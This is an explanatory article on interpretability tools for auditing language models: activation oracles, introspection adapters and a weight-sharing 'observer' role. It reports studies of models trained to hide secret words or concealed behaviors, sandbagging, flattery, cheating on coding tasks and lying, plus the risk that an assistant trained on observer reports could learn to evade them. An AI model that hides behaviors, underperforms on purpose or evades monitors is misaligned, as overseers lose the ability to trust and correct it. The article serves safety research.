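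An oracle can also get an answer right by reconstructing the target's text from its activations and reading the answer from that text, as any outside reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem, called text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it by training targets on facts about 100 invented people. They then gave a target only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for details that weren't in the text, such as the person's favorite food. The openly released models got about 14% right, up from 5% without oracle training, and Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. To discourage text inversion during training, *Building Better Activation Oracles* uses a second language model to split the target's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the later part that is hard to answer from the text of the earlier part.

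An oracle's answer also doesn't show whether it is a guess. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on secret words and found them right on 17% to 65% of samples. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. When the secret word was "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one. It worked much better to ask the same question twenty times and measure how often the most common answer came up, which gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, scoring each word directly was even more accurate.

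### Blind spots from training on the target

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training a new oracle on a fine-tuned target made the oracle worse at discovering what the target was hiding. Such training might be expected to help, because an oracle trained on the original model has had no exposure to the fine-tuned target's activations.

They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained oracles that differed only in which model supplied their training activations. The table gives results for targets that were trained only on the word game and would give hints.

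| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the hidden word (%) | Named the word or something close (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94 | 99 |
| Version hiding a different word | 71 | 86 |
| Version hiding the same word | 35 | 51 |

The differences were smaller when the targets had learned to refuse questions about their secret, which made them harder for every oracle to read. The blind spot depended on the word rather than the target. When a target hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" activations assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon".

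The information reached the oracle, since a simple classifier could identify the hidden word from the oracle's late activations far more often than the one time in five expected by chance. Switching off the oracle's LoRA updates in layers 18 to 23 also raised the probability of the hidden word. The oracle probably missed the word because every training example carried a trace of "leaf" but "leaf" was almost never the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore the trace. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact mechanism, and they studied one model with five words.

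Auditors therefore cannot assume that an explanation is reliable just because the target model is unchanged. They may also be better off examining a fine-tuned model with an oracle trained on the original.

### Introspection adapters

An introspection adapter goes into the model that it is supposed to describe. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, started from one original model M, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and made hundreds of fine-tuned versions M + Δᵢ. Each had a known behavior, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single LoRA adapter A across these versions to minimize

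L(A) = −average of ln p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)

where x is a general question about the model's habits and y is a correct description of that version's behavior. Only A changes during this training. A second stage trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors they were trained not to admit. An AI investigator questions each model, using one or more tools, and makes ten guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals.

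The report comes from M + Δᵢ + A, but the auditor wants to know about M + Δᵢ. One reason to trust the report as evidence about M + Δᵢ is that A is the same for every model. If one model consistently reports bad spelling and another consistently reports flattery, the difference must come from the models. The adapter also seems to add little knowledge. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rank-one adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter draws out information the model already has.

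The same reasoning gives no support to whatever the reports have in common, since that could come from A. When the team loaded the adapter into the original Llama, many of the behaviors it reported came from the training set and were not real. They also tried it on two models that deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. These models mentioned such behavior in 33.0% of their responses, but so did comparable models without it in 15.8% of theirs. Suppose that one model in ten sandbags. With these rates, a single response that mentions sandbagging raises the probability only from 10% to

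(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 19%

An auditor therefore needs to check a report with the adapter switched off. If the report mentions spelling errors, for example, the auditor can give M + Δᵢ misspelled text and see what it does.

Introspection adapters are much better at reporting behaviors that fine-tuning added than behaviors the original model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by using models that already had a hidden behavior as the base for the whole procedure. One of these models praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it but behaved normally with other people. The adapter reported the two behaviors they tested in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning added the same behaviors after the adapter was trained. A behavior of the original model is present in every version the adapter trains on and is never the right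 answer, much like the hidden word in the oracle experiments.

### Reporting side effects

In these experiments, someone had planted the behavior on purpose. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, looked for side effects instead. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face and tested them on 1,523 safety-related prompts, with a language model scoring each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. For each category of harm c, the shift is

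Δe_c = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original

A positive shift means fine-tuning made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. The team then trained adapters to report these shifts, so each report explicitly compares the fine-tuned model with the original.

They also changed the design of the reporter. With an ordinary introspection adapter, a layer's output is

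Wx + Δh + BAx

where Δh is the fine-tuning update's contribution and BAx is the introspection adapter's. In the new design, it is

Wx + B[A₁ norm(Wx); A₂ norm(Δh)]

where B, A₁ and A₂ are trained, norm is a rescaling step and the semicolon joins two vectors end to end. The update Δh no longer goes straight into the output. The trained module only reads it. So while the system writes its report, the fine-tuned model is not running. What runs is the original network with a module that takes the fine-tuning update as data. Adding Δh back in the usual way lowered the score on one test from 32.5 to 26.6, although that version's results varied widely between runs. A system can apparently describe a model without running it as one of its parts.

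The reports are still not very accurate. One test asked whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither, using models and categories of harm that were absent from training. For Qwen, the new design was right 56% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary introspection adapter and 48% for always giving the most common answer in the training data. For Gemma, it was right 52% of the time, barely above the 51% for the most common answer. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations did about as well overall, and better when only the categories were new. Unlike the classifier, the adapter can also describe what changed.

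### An observer in the same model as the assistant

In November 2026, the AI research lab Transluce released a design in which the explainer and the model it describes share the trained weights as well as the original ones. Chat models use special markers to show whether a message comes from the user or the assistant. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a third role to Qwen3.6-27B, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant, such as whether it lied in its last reply. These questions and answers stay out of the assistant's context, but both roles use the same rank-32 LoRA adapter, so training the observer also changes the assistant.

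Much of the training data consists of questions about what the assistant will do next, with answers based on five sampled replies. The rest comes from replies written under an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The observer sees the reply but not the instruction, and must answer questions about the assistant's behavior.

All these answers describe the assistant before training. If training changes it, the observer may learn to describe an assistant that "no longer exists". The Transluce team tried to prevent this by alternating the observer's training with on-policy distillation. In this step, the current model writes answers to ordinary prompts and is trained to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to the original model's. This resembles replay with text that the original generated, but here the current model writes the text, so the correction applies to what the assistant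 now tends to write. With LoRA, the original model stays available as the teacher.

The team tested the observer on five kinds of misbehavior, including flattering the user and cheating on coding tasks. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of misbehavior gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
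|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Asking the assistant after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Observer built on Inkling-Small | 0.684 |
| Observer built on Nemotron 3 Super | 0.647 |

The last two observers were trained on the same data about Qwen but did not share its weights. The paper presents their low scores as evidence that access to the assistant's own weights helps. The gap between them and the observer that shares Qwen's weights probably overstates the benefit, because GLM-5.3 doesn't share those weights either and did much better than both without any of this training. Some of their deficit may come from the models themselves or from how they responded to the training. The weight-sharing observer's lead over GLM-5.3 is a more cautious estimate of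 its advantage, but it combines the effects of shared weights and training.

The observer scored 0.907 on replies written by the original Qwen, before any observer training. It read those replies using the trained weights, so its activations were not exactly the ones that had produced them. It scored 0.899 on replies from the trained assistant, which shares its weights.

### How far the assistant drifted

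According to an appendix to the Transluce paper, the assistant kept its capabilities, and the test scores largely support this. When the assistant answered without written reasoning, its score fell from 66.8% to 64.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but rose from 77.3% to 82.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Its score also fell by 3.3 points on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, which is one question out of 30. With written reasoning, no score fell by more than 1.5 points.

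The trained assistant's behavior changed more. The team gave it 120 prompts from the observer's training data and checked whether the old answers about its behavior still applied. They did for 70% of the prediction questions and 34% of the hidden-trait questions. These figures exaggerate the drift, because a description of one reply may not fit another, even from the same model. About 15% of the hidden-trait answers also quoted a different reply from the one they were attached to. But the assistant's median reply also became shorter, falling from 178 to 140 words on the prediction prompts and from 462 to 314 on the hidden-trait prompts.

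Under one kind of pressure, the trained assistant gave false answers about as often as the original, in roughly 1% of cases. But it gave them on 29 questions, 14 of which the original had answered truthfully.

Surprisingly, the assistant became easier to monitor. Every other method did better on average with the trained assistant than with the original. The score for asking the assistant what it had done rose from 0.776 to 0.892, while the score for GLM-5.3 reading the transcripts rose only from 0.828 to 0.848. The paper suggests that the assistant's misbehavior may be more visible in its text, that the observer's skill at reporting may have carried over to the assistant, or that the assistant's activations may have become easier to decode. Results on flattery give some support to the last explanation, because observer training raised the activation oracle's score there from 0.638 to 0.829,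 while honesty training left it almost unchanged at 0.639.

This is good news for anyone who plans to use the trained assistant, but also evidence that the assistant is no longer the original model. The score of 0.892 doesn't measure how candid the original model was.

### Whether explanations follow the drift

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, directly tested whether a trained model's explanations describe its behavior before training or its current behavior. They asked Qwen3-8B how its answers would change if part of the prompt were missing. For example, the original model might answer A when a question includes the hint "A", and B when it doesn't. The model is then trained to say that removing the hint changes its answer. But if the trained model no longer follows hints and answers B either way, that explanation would describe only the original model correctly.

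The team trained the model on

loss = explanation loss + λ KL(original ‖ current)

where the second term penalizes changes in the model's ordinary answers. With the penalty, behavior still drifted somewhat, but the explanations mostly followed it. When the old and current behavior called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fit its current behavior 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on the three tasks. Without the penalty, its explanations fit the original better than they fit the model itself.

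Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations follow the model's current behavior when enough of the training labels still fit that behavior. In one experiment, the effect appeared when at least 70% of the labels fit and the rest were random errors, but it disappeared at 60%. Agreement alone can't fully explain the effect, because labels from a Llama model also worked, even though they matched the original Qwen's labels on only 53% of questions. A test of different learning rates also gave some evidence against the hypothesis.

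These results suggest that distillation in the Transluce design, besides slowing the assistant's drift, may help the observer keep up with the drift that remains. Guo and colleagues mostly used full fine-tuning, however, and with LoRA they recovered the effect only at higher ranks.

### What shared weights buy and what they put at risk

Sharing the original model's weights helps the explainer. Fine-tuned versions of one model represent things similarly enough that an oracle trained on the original can interpret them, and an introspection adapter trained on some of them can work on others. But the explainer also inherits the original's faults, and training can teach it to ignore those faults. The Transluce paper raises a related concern that misbehavior learned by the assistant could spread to the observer. It also advises against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the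 assistant could learn to evade them.

Using the trained weights for the assistant as well as the observer risks changing the model being described, and doesn't seem necessary for good reports. A developer could run the assistant with the adapter off and load it only to question the observer about the finished conversation. The main Transluce test in effect did this, since the original model had written the replies, and the observer scored slightly higher there than on the trained assistant. People would then be using the original model as their assistant, but each conversation would have to be processed twice.

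An activated adapter, which leaves the activations for earlier text unchanged, might avoid that drawback. An observer trained this way would work from the same activations that produced the assistant's reply, but developers would need to test whether it is as accurate. Either arrangement would also lose the improvement in the assistant itself. A developer who wants the assistant to be easier to monitor has to deploy the changed model and repeat any safety tests that the original passed.
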